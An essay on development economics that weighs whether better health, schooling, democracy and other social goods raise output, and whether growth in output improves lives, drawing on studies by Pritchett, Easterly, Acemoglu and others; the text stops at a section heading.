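GiveWell discounted earlier Kenyan results by 80 to 90 per cent because it was unsure they would hold elsewhere, yet it continued to recommend deworming charities. That is reasonable because the treatment is very cheap, and *Deworming and Development* put its cost at about 25 cents per child per year. If we cut the 13 per cent gain in hourly earnings by 90 per cent, someone who would have earned $1,000 a year earns $13 more every year, in return for less than a dollar's worth of pills, so a government that cared only about output should still buy them.

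### Why a country can gain less than its people do

If one worker in a large economy becomes 10 per cent more productive, she can expect to earn about 10 per cent more. If every worker becomes 10 per cent more productive, output rises by less than 10 per cent because they share the same land and machines. With labour's share of income at 0.6, the rise is only 5.9 per cent (1.1 raised to the power 0.6 is 1.059). If better health also makes the workforce and the population 10 per cent larger, output per person rises by just 1.9 per cent. Investment later makes up much of the difference, but not all of it, because the supply of land is fixed.

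Studies of individuals usually miss a programme's effects on the rest of the economy, because they compare people who benefited from it with others in the same economy. The Kenyan experiment, for example, cannot show whether a man who found a job in the city took one that somebody else would otherwise have had.

Indonesia's government built more than 61,000 primary schools in the 1970s. In 2001 the economist Esther Duflo estimated that each extra year of schooling from this programme raised people's wages by about 7 to 11 per cent. But in 2004 she found that the wages of workers who had been too old to attend the new schools fell by 3.8 to 10 per cent for every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of primary-school graduates in the workforce. Duflo concluded that investment in physical capital hadn't kept up with the supply of educated workers.

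Educated workers also need firms that can use what they know. If a country has few such firms, perhaps because electricity is unreliable or courts are corrupt, more graduates compete for the same jobs and some end up doing work they could have done without the extra schooling. A school-building programme may therefore do little for output until there are more such firms. Ashraf and colleagues make a similar point about health, and suggest that countries attract foreign investment after a large improvement in health so that the growing workforce has capital to work with.

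### Years at school and what people learn

An extra year of school raises a person's income by about 10 per cent on average, according to the research that Bloom and colleagues review. Poor countries sent far more children to school after 1960, so their output per worker should have grown faster. But Lant Pritchett's 2001 paper, *Where Has All the Education Gone?*, found that output per worker did not grow faster in countries where workers' schooling rose more quickly, which agrees with Benhabib and Spiegel's earlier findings.

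Pritchett suggested several reasons, which may apply in different places. In some countries, schools were so bad that pupils learned very little. In others, pupils learned plenty, but the demand for educated workers grew more slowly than the supply. Where government was corrupt, the best-paid work for a clever graduate may have made everyone else poorer, such as extracting bribes.

Alan Krueger and Mikael Lindahl, also writing in 2001, put much of the blame on bad data. Old figures for average schooling contain many errors, which matter more when researchers look at the change from one figure to the next. Over ten or twenty years, when the real changes are larger, they did find that output grew more in countries where schooling grew more. Bloom, Canning and Sevilla likewise found that a year of school raised national output about as much as it raised individual earnings. They found no evidence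 that educated workers make other people more productive, as Lucas assumed, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann think that schooling should be measured by test scores rather than years at school. Their 2012 paper, *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, compared the growth of 50 countries from 1960 to 2000 with their pupils' scores in international maths and science tests. Countries that scored 100 points higher on the scale of PISA, an international test for 15-year-olds, grew nearly 2 percentage points a year faster. Initial income and years of schooling together explained about a quarter of the differences in growth. Adding test scores raised the share to about three quarters, and years of schooling then made no clear difference.

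This fits Pritchett's suggestion that many schools taught very little, but the test scores may not have caused the growth. By the time many of the tests took place, well after 1960, several of the East Asian countries with the best scores had already been growing fast for years. Growth pays for better schools, and parents who expect their children to find good jobs may push them to study harder.

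Hanushek and Woessmann tried to deal with this by looking at immigrants in the United States. Immigrants from countries with high test scores earned more if they had gone to school in those countries, but not if they had gone to school in America. That is good evidence that schools, and not just culture, make people more productive, but it is again evidence about individuals. In 2017 Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye compared the same test scores with growth in a later period and found a much weaker relationship.

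It is also unclear from forty years of data whether better teaching raises the growth rate permanently or only raises output to a much higher level over several decades. Test scores, like institutions, tend to change slowly, so if they had a lasting effect on growth, a country's growth rate should tend to persist too. Pritchett and Summers found that growth rates persist only weakly, which counts against a lasting effect.

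The estimates of Bloom and colleagues look more like a level effect. In their comparison, one more year of average schooling was associated with annual growth 0.7 percentage points faster over five years and 0.3 points faster over 35 years. An extra 0.3 points a year for 35 years adds up to about 11 per cent, which is close to how much a year of school raises one person's income.

A more recent study gives schooling a much larger role. In *Distributional Growth Accounting* (2025), the economist Amory Gethin combined surveys covering nearly all of the world's population with estimates of how much schooling raises earnings. He calculated that education accounts for about 45 per cent of global economic growth between 1980 and 2019, and for 60 per cent of income growth among the poorest fifth of people. Much of this contribution arose because new technology made educated workers more valuable.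 Gethin's method accounts for the fall in the wage premium for education as more people become educated, which is a major improvement on simply adding up individual gains. But it still assumes that higher wages reflect higher output, which Pritchett doubted for badly governed countries.

### Does one investment make another pay better?

In a 2019 paper about American children born between the 1950s and the 1970s, Rucker Johnson and Kirabo Jackson tested Cunha and Heckman's claim that early learning makes later investment more effective. Head Start reached different counties in different years, and court rulings raised school spending in some districts but not others, so children received both, one or neither. For poor children, both Head Start and higher school spending led to more education and higher earnings, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects.

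An experiment in Tanzania had a similar result. Isaac Mbiti and colleagues studied 350 schools, giving some extra money, some bonuses for teachers whose pupils did well, and some both. After two years the money alone had not improved test scores, and the evidence for the bonuses alone was mixed. Scores clearly improved in schools that got both, by more than the sum of the separate effects. This suggests that resources such as textbooks are more useful when teachers have a reason to use them.

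Maya Rossin-Slater and Miriam Wüst found evidence of the opposite in Denmark. They studied preschools for poor children that opened between 1933 and 1960, some in places where nurses already visited babies at home. Preschool alone led to more schooling and, for men, higher incomes. These gains were about 85 per cent smaller for children who had also had nurse visits, probably because nurses and preschools partly solved the same problems, so children already helped by one had less to gain from the other.

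So a government can't assume that spending on health will make its spending on schools more effective. Bloom and colleagues suggest that improving health does most for growth where health is very poor, and that education does relatively more where health is already moderately good. They also warn that the evidence on how such investments interact is very limited.

### How strong is the link?

Better health and more skill seem to raise output, but the evidence for a lasting increase in the growth rate is weak. In a simulation by Ashraf and colleagues, a 1 per cent rise in life expectancy eventually raises output per person by about 0.35 per cent. Even if every 1 per cent rise in output raised life expectancy by 1 per cent in return, which is a very generous assumption, a 1 per cent gain in output would grow to only about 1.5 per cent before the feedback died away. The effect of health alone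 is therefore far too weak to make output compound.

The feedback through schooling is stronger. Where adults have spent an average of eight years at school, 1 per cent more schooling is about one extra month. If each extra year raises output by 10 per cent, that month would raise it by about 0.8 per cent. If schooling always rose in proportion to output, the feedback would turn a 1 per cent gain in output into 5 per cent. But years at school can't keep rising in proportion to output for long. For the feedback to continue, people would have to learn more and more in each year, and none of these studies shows that they can.

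## Does growth in output bring better lives?

Better health and schooling seem to raise output only modestly, but higher output seems to improve health and schooling much more. In Denmark, a rich country, hardly any parents lose a small child, and nearly every home has clean water and electricity. If growth reliably brings such things, a government that aims to raise output will also get most of them.

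In *The Case for Economic Growth as the Path to Better Human Wellbeing*, Pritchett (2024) sets out the evidence in detail. He writes about poor countries, where he thinks donors have come to neglect growth in favour of programmes for particular groups or diseases.

### What "necessary and sufficient" means

Pritchett claims that growth is "empirically necessary and empirically sufficient" for a decent material standard of living. He means that no country on record has reached that standard while its income stayed low, and that almost no country has reached a high income without also reaching that standard. He calls this a fact and not a theorem, since exceptions are always possible.

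For poverty, he used 389 World Bank observations, each covering one country in one year. He compared median consumption, the amount consumed by the person in the middle of the distribution, with the share of people living on less than $5.50 a day (adjusted for local prices). At least 65 per cent of people were poor where the median was below $1,353 a year, and fewer than 2 per cent were poor where it was above $7,000. A curve based on the median alone accounts for 98.8 per cent of the variation in poverty.

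Some of this fit is true by definition. If the median person lives on the poverty line of $5.50 a day, about $2,000 a year, then half the population is poor, and if the median is $1,353, more than half must be. But the fit also reflects an observed pattern, that the poor seldom fall far behind the median as a country grows. In China, inequality in the cities roughly doubled between 1981 and 2015, yet the share of people living on less than $1.90 a day fell from 95.6 to 1.2 per cent. Growth in the median predicts all but about one percentage point of that fall.

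The same arithmetic weakens Pritchett's comparison of growth with anti-poverty programmes. In Egypt in 2015, 61.9 per cent of people lived on less than $5.50 a day. The lowest rate in any country with Egypt's median was 55.6 per cent, whereas 25 years of average growth would bring Egypt's rate down to 28.3 per cent. But the median Egyptian was below that line, so holding the median fixed rules out any programme large enough to help that person.

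His claim about how much actual programmes achieve is better supported. In Niger, adding psychological support to a cash transfer raised people's consumption from $1.70 to $1.88 a day, at very little cost. In Vietnam, median consumption rose from $1.87 to $8.87 a day over about two decades of growth.

### Basic needs and the one exception

Pritchett also built an index of basic needs with a co-author, Lewis. They started with 82 indicators of health, education, living conditions and the natural environment, and kept those most closely correlated with the rest. They kept vaccination and primary schooling, for example, but dropped obesity and university education. The index runs from 1 for Chad to 100 for Japan, and output per person accounts for 88 per cent of the differences between countries' scores.

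Choosing indicators that correlate with one another probably favours those that also correlate with income. But Pritchett reports nearly the same result with an index from the Social Progress Imperative, which set out to measure progress without economic data because it thought people put too much emphasis on growth.

Equatorial Guinea is the one clear exception. Its measured output is high because it exports oil, but nearly all the gains go to a small group around the president. Other oil states, such as Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, meet basic needs well, though less well than their incomes would suggest.

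Growth matters most for basic needs in poor and middle-income countries. In countries like Zambia, Nigeria and India, 10 per cent more output per person goes with a rise of over 6 per cent in the index. In Indonesia, China and Brazil the figure is still over 4 per cent. The link weakens above about $17,000 per person and is very small by about $40,000, roughly Portugal's level. Nearly everyone has the basics by that point, so we can learn little from this evidence about whether Denmark or the United States should try to grow faster.

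Growth doesn't have to favour the poor to help with basic needs. Pritchett estimates that 1 per cent growth in Bangladesh raises the index by 0.66 per cent if everyone's income grows at the same rate, and by 0.59 per cent if the richest tenth gains twice as fast as the poorest. Even fairly well-off Bangladeshis are poor by world standards, and they also spend extra money on basics. In Brazil, where the rich are much richer, the same tilt lowers the gain from 0.53 to 0.42 per cent. (He assumes that households at a given income respond as whole countries do, and admits that this isn't quite solid.)

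### What a correlation of levels can't show

Good government may make an economy grow and also make its clinics work, so rich countries could have healthier people even if an extra dollar of output did nothing for health. Better health also raises output modestly, which explains some of the correlation between the two. A country's present income is also the result of centuries of history. Denmark differs from Chad in many ways besides income, so we can learn little from comparing them about what ten years of faster growth would do for Chad.

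In *Life During Growth* (1999), the economist William Easterly examined 81 indicators of the quality of life between 1960 and 1990, including measures of health, education, democracy and crime. Nearly all were better in richer countries. But when he compared each country with its own past, growth clearly improved only 10 of the 81 by more than the general trend over time did. With a stricter method designed to isolate the effect of growth, the number was 6 out of 69.

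This doesn't show that growth is useless. Easterly suggested that its benefits may take a long time to arrive, in which case thirty years of data would miss many of them. He also thought that global progress might matter more to a country than its own growth.

There is better evidence that income affects child deaths. Pritchett and Summers (1996), in *Wealthier is Healthier*, used only the part of each country's growth that they could predict from things unlikely to affect health directly, such as changes in the prices of its exports. They found that 10 per cent more income eventually lowers infant and child mortality by 2 to 4 per cent. They estimated that slow growth in the 1980s caused more than half a million child deaths in the developing world in 1990 alone. Baird, Friedman and Schady (2012), in *Aggregate Income Shocks and Infant Mortality in the Developing World*, studied 1.7 million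 births in 59 countries and found that more babies died when national income dipped. Institutions rarely change that quickly, so they can't easily explain the pattern.

But income explains only part of the progress. The United Nations estimates that deaths before age five fell by 60 per cent between 1990 and 2023, from 93 per 1,000 births to 37. Average world income roughly doubled over that time. By Pritchett and Summers' estimates, a doubling of income lowers child mortality by 13 to 24 per cent, so most of the fall must have had other causes.

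### Longer lives at the same income

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person. The Preston curve rises steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones. Preston drew it for the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s, and each time it had moved upwards, so people lived longer than those in an equally rich country had a generation earlier. He attributed 75 to 90 per cent of the rise in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s to this upward shift, and the rest to countries getting richer.

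The curve has kept shifting upward, by about eight years of life expectancy since 1950, according to Halstead and Hillebrandt's *Growth and the case against randomista development* (2020). They also point out that, on today's curve, a rise in income from $1,000 to $32,500 per person, which South Korea achieved in sixty years, corresponds to a gain of more than twenty years. This is a correlation, so growth may not cause all of the gain.

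Much of the shift came from cheap medicine and public health. Pritchett himself cites an estimate that childhood vaccination accounts for 40 per cent of the worldwide fall in infant deaths since 1974. Supporters of growth can point out that rich countries developed most of the vaccines. Weil, whose survey of the subject came up in the replies to Halstead and Hillebrandt, thinks that the major medical advances would probably not have happened without industrialisation. But he thinks that political will and competent institutions now matter more than GDP for health in poor countries, because so many cheap treatments already exist.

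Some poor places have achieved good health with low output per person. Around 1990, Sri Lankans lived about five years longer than Brazilians, with less than a quarter of Brazil's output per person at market exchange rates. Costa Ricans have lived about as long as Americans for decades on a fraction of the income. People in Kerala are also in good health by Indian standards.

In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen described two ways for a poor country to lengthen lives. South Korea followed the one they called growth-mediated, in which incomes rise widely and the government spends part of the proceeds on health and schooling. In the other, which they called support-led, the government provides basic health care, schooling and food without waiting for the country to get rich. Sen later explained that a poor country can afford this because clinics and primary schools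 mostly need people, and nurses and teachers cost little where wages are low.

China took the support-led route before its economy grew. Its life expectancy rose from 44 in 1960 to 66 in 1979, when its market reforms had barely begun, while the world average rose from 53 to 63. The 1960 figure is probably too low for a fair comparison, because China was in a famine that year. Drèze and Sen calculated that if India's death rate in the mid-1980s had been as low as China's, 3.9 million fewer Indians would have died each year. They concluded that ordinary deprivation in India killed more people every eight years than China's famine had.

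These cases show that a country can achieve long life, which most people would put near the top of any list, before its economy grows. They don't refute Pritchett, though, because his index also includes things like electricity and sanitation, which cost much more than vaccines.

Sri Lanka's record is hard to copy just by spending more, because it also takes a government that can run clinics. In *Economic growth, to a non-development economist friend*, Pritchett describes research he did with Deon Filmer in the 1990s. Many treatments could save a child for between $100 and $1,000. But when Pritchett and Filmer compared what countries actually spent on health, they found no reliable effect on child mortality, and their best estimate implied that each life saved cost millions of dollars.

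### Growth or single health programmes?

Halstead and Hillebrandt wrote for charitable donors, many of whom give only to programmes that have succeeded in randomised trials. They argue that research and advocacy for better economic policy could do far more good than such programmes. Handing out deworming pills, for example, does not explain why Denmark is richer than Uganda.

One of their comparisons is with the Graduation programme, which gives very poor families livestock, training and some money to live on. In trials it returned about $1.60 for each dollar spent, so $1 billion spent in Ethiopia would be worth about $16 per person. They contrast this with Pritchett's estimate that faster growth after India's reforms was worth $3.6 trillion. The Ford Foundation had helped fund a think tank in Delhi that argued for such reforms. Suppose it gave $36 million, which raised the chance of an effective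 think tank by 10 percentage points, and the think tank raised the chance of reform by one percentage point. The expected gain would be $3.6 billion, or $100 for each dollar given.

The gift had to raise the chance of India's boom by only one in 62,500 to match the Graduation programme. Nobody can measure so small an increase, which makes the argument hard to refute and hard to rely on. The calculation is also based on a country that boomed. Donors have paid for economic advice in many countries that didn't, and a fair estimate of the return would include those gifts.

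Several economists and aid researchers doubt that anyone knows how to cause a boom. One reader of the essay said that governments have abandoned most of the obviously terrible policies. Hillebrandt replied that about a fifth of countries still have them. Another reader, a Brazilian living in Chile, warned that voters often oppose policies meant to raise growth, and would be suspicious of foreigners who promoted them. A later essay, *Economic policy in poor countries*, argues that work on policy must offer higher returns than programmes tested in trials. One commenter replied that the returns could be high but are not necessarily higher on average.

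The case for growth looks strongest where economists warn against disaster. Pritchett argues that collapses are easier to predict than booms, and cites Venezuela as a country that ignored good advice. That fits Cowen's view that economists know more about what damages growth than about what speeds it up. This is a good reason to fund competent economic advice, but not to stop buying vaccines. Pritchett also supports cost-effective programmes alongside growth.

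### Does welfare compound when output does?

Alexander Berger, of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, objected more fundamentally that Halstead and Hillebrandt were counting dollars, when a dollar does much less for a rich person than for a poor one. In dollars, a reform of American zoning laws that raised US output by 5 per cent would be worth six times as much as India's growth booms put together. Berger thought welfare probably rises with the logarithm of income, and he noted that taking logarithms generally removes the compounding.

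With logarithmic utility,

welfare = ln(c)

where c is a person's consumption. A lasting 10 per cent rise adds ln(1.1), or 0.095 units, every year, whether people live on $1,000 or $100,000. If the economy grows at a steady 2 per cent, welfare rises by 0.02 units each year. Output compounds, but welfare climbs in equal steps.

A more general formula is

welfare = c^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

where η, as in Ramsey's formula for the discount rate, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η is 1, the logarithm takes the place of this formula. The table shows how much welfare a lasting 10 per cent rise in consumption adds in a single year, if consumption starts at 1 and grows by 2 per cent a year.

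| η | Now | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.263 | 0.707 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 1.26 | 0.094 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.013 | 0.002 |

If η is below 1, Cowen's argument works, because a level effect on output becomes more valuable as the economy grows. If η is exactly 1, compounding no longer gives output an advantage over other lasting improvements. A lasting gain in output still eventually outweighs any one-off gain, as long as nobody discounts the future, but so does any other improvement that permanently adds 0.095 units a year, such as ending a painful disease.

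If η is 2, the welfare that the 10 per cent rise adds each year shrinks towards zero, as if the government discounted it at 2 per cent a year, even though the government gives future people's welfare full weight. The total added over all future years is only 51 times what the rise adds in the first year. Welfare also has a ceiling, and doubling consumption once takes people halfway to it.

A lasting rise in the growth rate of output adds more to utility over time than a one-off rise in its level. If utility is logarithmic, raising growth from 2 to 3 per cent adds about 0.01 units of utility in the first year, 0.02 in the second and nearly one in the hundredth. But the gain grows by about the same amount each year rather than compounding, and lasting effects on growth seem to be rare.

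How the benefit of a lasting gain in output changes over time depends heavily on η. In 2008 Richard Layard and colleagues used surveys of life satisfaction to estimate η at 1.26. At that value, the yearly benefit falls by about two fifths over a century.

Surveys may not settle the matter, though. As *Time is Knowledge* (2024) points out, they record the combined effect of how income changes happiness and how people report their happiness. Someone who answers 8 out of 10 has little room to report getting happier, so the curve could flatten even if happiness itself doesn't. The true η could therefore be lower than 1.26, which would help Cowen's argument.

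But Cowen doesn't seem to think welfare compounds for long. When Wiblin asked in the Conversations with Tyler interview whether technology could make life a hundred or a thousand times better, Cowen doubted it and guessed that life could become twice as good and quite a bit longer. If so, output could grow a thousandfold while the quality of each life only doubled.

### Are richer people happier?

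Within a country, richer people report being happier on average. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000, although their satisfaction with life kept going up. Matthew Killingsworth later found no such plateau. He and Kahneman then worked together, with Barbara Mellers, and reported in 2023 that happiness keeps rising with the logarithm of income for most people. It levels off, at around $100,000, only among the unhappiest fifth or so.

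Richer people may be happier for other reasons, such as better health, but money itself seems to help. A 2020 study of Swedish lottery winners found that large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, but had smaller effects on how happy they felt.

Recent studies of what Americans write online are less consistent. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025) analysed 2.6 billion social media posts and found that household income had no significant effect on expressed happiness once other factors, including life satisfaction, were held constant. The result may therefore leave out happiness that comes from being satisfied with a good income. *Mobile but Miserable* (2026) found that higher median incomes were associated with more happiness, life satisfaction and optimism.

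None of this shows that growth makes a whole country happier. In the 1970s the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. He later pointed to China, where output per person quadrupled in two decades with no improvement in life satisfaction. One explanation is that people compare themselves with their neighbours, and a pay rise for everyone leaves that comparison unchanged.

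Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008. Using data from many more countries, they found that richer countries are happier than poorer ones by about as much as the gap between richer and poorer people within a country would predict, and that happiness usually rises with growth. The United States was an exception in their data too. Halstead and Hillebrandt report the same pattern across countries. Every country with output above $20,000 per person has an average life satisfaction of at least 5 out of 10, and almost all countries below $3,000 average 5 or lower. Growth probably makes poor countries happier, but the evidence that it does so in rich ones is much weaker.

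Cowen supports the link mainly with evidence that richer people within a country are happier, but we would expect the same if only relative income mattered. He argues more convincingly that surveys miss some of the benefits of growth. Kenyans say they are fairly satisfied with their health care, but probably because they are used to a lower standard. Surveys also leave out people who died young because nobody had yet invented the medicine they needed.

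That makes growth more valuable than it appears from happiness surveys, especially in poor countries. But people are living longer partly because new medicines have raised life expectancy at a given income, which shifts the Preston curve upward. A poor country can benefit from these medicines without much growth of its own.

Cowen can also answer as a pluralist. Even if happiness levels off, he thinks growth will keep bringing more creativity, freedom and choice. Pritchett's figures give this some support. He estimated how a country's scores on the Social Progress Index would change if its output per person rose from about $3,400 to $13,500, and if its government also improved from the level of the bottom third of countries to that of the middle third. Growth contributed more than better government to personal freedom and access to higher education. For political rights, tolerance, personal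 safety and the environment, better government mattered far more, and growth's contribution was small or negative.

Pluralism can save the compounding argument only if some of these values keep growing in proportion to output long after a country is rich. Pritchett's estimates don't show this. A country at $13,500 per person is about as rich as Colombia, and Cowen hopes to triple incomes in countries that are already several times richer.

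## Does an output target miss social goods that rise and fall?

Pritchett estimates that growth does little for political rights, tolerance or personal safety, and a country can lose all three while it gets richer. A government that tracked only output might not notice. But someone who wants to maximise output can reply that these goods rise and fall, so any gain in them is temporary, while a gain in output can last.

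Whether that is right depends partly on which goods actually rise and fall. Here, a social good is cyclical if it moves up and down over long periods without a steady trend. The swings needn't be regular, but the record has to cover more than one, because half a swing looks like a trend. Political freedom, trust, economic equality and civic peace seem likely to meet this definition.

### Freedom and trust

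The political scientist Samuel Huntington described democracy as spreading in waves. By his count, the world had 29 democracies in the early 1920s, 12 in 1942, 36 in 1962 and 30 in 1975. A third wave had begun in Portugal in 1974. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 95 democracies at that wave's peak in 2016 and 87 in 2025. Its index of liberal democracy runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties and checks on the government. How far the index has fallen depends on how much weight each country is given.

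| Countries weighted by | Peak | Fall by 2025 | Year with a similar level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all equal) | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| Population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| GDP | 0.60 in 2000 | 36% | None in the past 50 years |

The GDP-weighted average exaggerates the decline, because it falls whenever China's economy outgrows the others, even if nobody loses any freedom. The share of people living in democracies fell from 50 per cent in 2005 to 26 per cent in 2025, but India, which the report now classes as an autocracy, accounts for most of that fall. The scores also depend on experts' judgement. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2023 that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little global decline.

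For the average person, then, political freedom appears to have risen and fallen over the past fifty years. Over two centuries, however, it has trended upward. Hardly anyone lived in a democracy in 1800, and each low point has been higher than the last. Political freedom therefore fails the test, although it can decline for decades at a time.

The record for trust is too short to judge. In 1972, 46 per cent of Americans said that most people can be trusted, but by 2018 only 34 per cent did. In Denmark the share rose from 47 per cent in 1979 to 79 per cent in 2009.

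### Equality

In 1955 the economist Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality rises as workers move from farms to factories and later falls. It was falling in rich countries when he wrote, but it has risen in nearly all of them since the late 1970s. Branko Milanovic sees this as the start of a second wave. He blames new technology, globalisation and the shift from factory work to services, where pay varies more and workers find it harder to organise. In his account, plagues and wars caused earlier waves, before industrialisation, by making labour scarce, which raised wages until the population recovered. He expects the present wave to turn eventually, through either benign forces, such as technology that helps unskilled workers, or malign ones, such as war.

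Alfani (2024), in *Inequality in history*, finds that inequality has mostly risen for seven centuries in the Western countries with the longest records. It fell only in the century or so after the Black Death and between 1914 and the mid-1970s. Alfani objects to Milanovic's view that inequality moves in waves, because one of those waves would have to rise from about 1450 until 1914.

A catastrophe doesn't always make a society more equal. Italy's Gini index of wealth, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything, fell from just over 0.7 to about 0.62 after the Black Death. But when plague killed about 35 per cent of northern Italians in 1630, inequality kept rising. By then many rich families had legal arrangements that passed their estates intact to the next generation, and a slump in manufacturing kept wages from rising.

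If Alfani is right, equality fails the test too, because its long-run trend is downward. It could take centuries to recover by itself.

### Civic peace

The best-known theory about civic peace, meaning freedom from rebellion and civil war, comes from Peter Turchin. He argues that farming societies went through "secular cycles" of two or three centuries. As the population grew, land became scarce, wages fell and rents rose. Landowners prospered, and their numbers grew until there were not enough positions of power for them all. Meanwhile the state ran short of money. Disappointed elites then led the discontented poor against it. War and disease cut the population, wages recovered, and the cycle began again.

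Turchin's index of instability is, roughly,

political stress = popular discontent × competition within the elite × the state's financial distress

Because the index multiplies its parts, doubling all three makes it eight times as high.

In 2010 Turchin forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, reported that demonstrations and riots had increased. But Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, point out that one successful forecast can't validate a theory. They reviewed 127 works in Turchin's field and found many that apply his theory but few that really test it.

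*The structural-demographic theory revisited* (Georgescu, 2023) tested Turchin's theory on American data. Turchin argues that wages lag behind because there are too many workers, but the supply of workers explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in wages between 1980 and 2016, while automation explained 63 per cent. Elite incomes also kept rising, whereas the model predicted that they would rise and then fall. Georgescu accepts that the theory has support for pre-industrial societies.

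Many historians doubt even that. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021), the Roman historian Bret Devereaux notes that estimates of Roman Italy's population run from about 5 million to three or four times that. The only figure for the size of the top property class is from 225 BC, so nobody can measure whether Rome had too many elites. He also thinks individuals matter too much for history to follow general laws. His example is the steppe, which had the conditions for a Mongol empire for two thousand years before Chinggis Khan built one.

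In 2021 *Nature* retracted an earlier study by Turchin's colleagues, based on the databank they share with him, after critics showed that it had treated gaps in the record as evidence that something was absent.

These are good objections to a law of history, but a good can be cyclical without following one. If peace depends on accidents and personalities, it still comes and goes, only less predictably. Before industrialisation, rebellion and civil war kept returning in most large states, so civic peace is probably cyclical. Everyday violence is not cyclical in this way. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that homicide rates in western Europe fell from over 20 per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to about 1 in the twentieth century.

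### The case for letting output decide

Only civic peace comes close to passing, but the output maximiser's argument doesn't really depend on the test. Even a good that trends upward may be unable to compound, because some goods have an upper limit, such as full democracy or equal shares of wealth.

Suppose one policy makes a country freer for 25 years, until a dictator takes over again, while another permanently raises its growth rate. If later benefits count as much as earlier ones, the extra output must eventually outweigh the years of freedom. Someone who favours maximising output can therefore accept that freedom matters a great deal and still give priority to benefits that compound.

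The argument depends on three questionable assumptions: that enough extra output can make up for lost freedom, that losing freedom doesn't slow growth, and that gains in freedom fade.

### Can output make up for lost freedom?

People do give up some freedom for higher incomes. Many workers from Kerala, for example, move to Gulf monarchies where they can't vote or safely criticise the government. Some people would say that no amount of money can make up for lost freedom, but taken literally, that would rule out giving up even the slightest freedom for any gain in income. Still, these workers choose to go and can usually come home, unlike someone jailed for a newspaper article.

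A weaker claim is more plausible, that output is a poor substitute for freedom and gets poorer as people get richer. Michael Hoel and Thomas Sterner worked out the mathematics in 2007 for environmental goods. If output grows at rate g while the amount of some other good stays fixed, the value of that good, measured in output, grows at the rate

g / σ

where σ measures how easily output can replace the good. Here is what happens to the value of a fixed amount of freedom after a century of 2 per cent growth.

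| σ | Value in output, compared with now | Value as a share of output, compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy to replace) | 2.7 times | 0.4 times |
| 1 | 7.2 times | The same |
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 52 times | 7.2 times |

The maximiser's argument works in the first row. In the last row, freedom becomes more important relative to output as the economy grows, even though freedom itself has not increased. Nobody has a reliable estimate of σ for political freedom, and it is hard to see how anyone could get one from surveys or wages.

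In the middle row, if welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption and people would give up a fifth of their income to avoid living under a dictatorship, a policy that permanently raised output by 1 per cent would take about 560 years to make up for 25 years of dictatorship. A policy that raised the growth rate from 2 to 2.1 per cent forever would take little more than a century. So the maximiser needs policies that permanently raise the growth rate, and few seem to do that.

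A cyclical good also has an average level, which can change permanently. Suppose a country used to spend half its years under dictators and now spends a quarter. On the same assumptions, that change is worth about as much as a permanent 6 per cent rise in output. Constitutions and independent courts are meant to produce such changes.

### Does losing freedom slow growth?

If dictatorship or civil war reduces output, an output maximiser should want to prevent it anyway. Mueller's corrected estimate is that the average civil war lowers output by 18 per cent.

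For democracy, the main evidence comes from Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*. They studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back. Countries tend to become democratic just after a dip in output, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix up the effect of democracy with the recovery. They dealt with this by taking each country's recent output into account:

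output this year = 0.79 × democracy + 0.96 × output in recent years + other influences

Each country is counted as either a democracy or not. Becoming a democracy raises output per person by about 0.8 per cent in the first year. Most of that gain carries over into the next year, when democracy adds another 0.8 per cent, and this repeats each year. The total gain reaches about 17 per cent after 25 years and levels off at about 21 per cent. Two other methods gave gains of 20 to 25 per cent. The gains apparently came from more investment, better schooling and health care, and less unrest.

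Other economists have disputed how much democracy raises output. Chen and co-authors (2019) corrected for a statistical bias and found a substantially larger effect. Eberhardt, in *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development*, agrees that democracy raises output but thinks the effect varies between countries. In his comment on *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, he showed that dropping a few observations changes the results. His own estimate is positive but about half as large.

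In *The Curse of Democracy*, Narita and Sudo (2021) reached the opposite conclusion for this century. They compared countries' growth from 2001 to 2019, using only the differences in democracy that they could predict from factors such as the death rate of early European settlers or the origin of a country's legal system. A rise in democracy of one standard deviation, about the gap between Mexico and Denmark, lowered growth by 2 percentage points a year.

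That effect is too large to believe. By Narita and Sudo's measure, the United States was three standard deviations more democratic than China, so democracy would explain 6 points of a growth gap of about 7. That would leave about 1 point for everything else, including China's chance to copy technology that the United States already had. Narita and Sudo admit that none of their five ways of predicting democracy is ideal, though they think it unlikely that all five are biased in the same direction. Acemoglu and colleagues have a better method, because they compare each country with its own past, so permanent differences between countries can't bias their results.

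Democracy probably raises output by 10 to 20 per cent. The gain is lasting, though it doesn't raise the long-run growth rate. Few reforms could match it, so an output maximiser has a strong reason to defend democracy. But that reason is less secure than it should be, because if better data showed that Narita and Sudo were right after all, the maximiser would have to oppose democracy, while most people would still object to censorship and torture.

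### Some gains last

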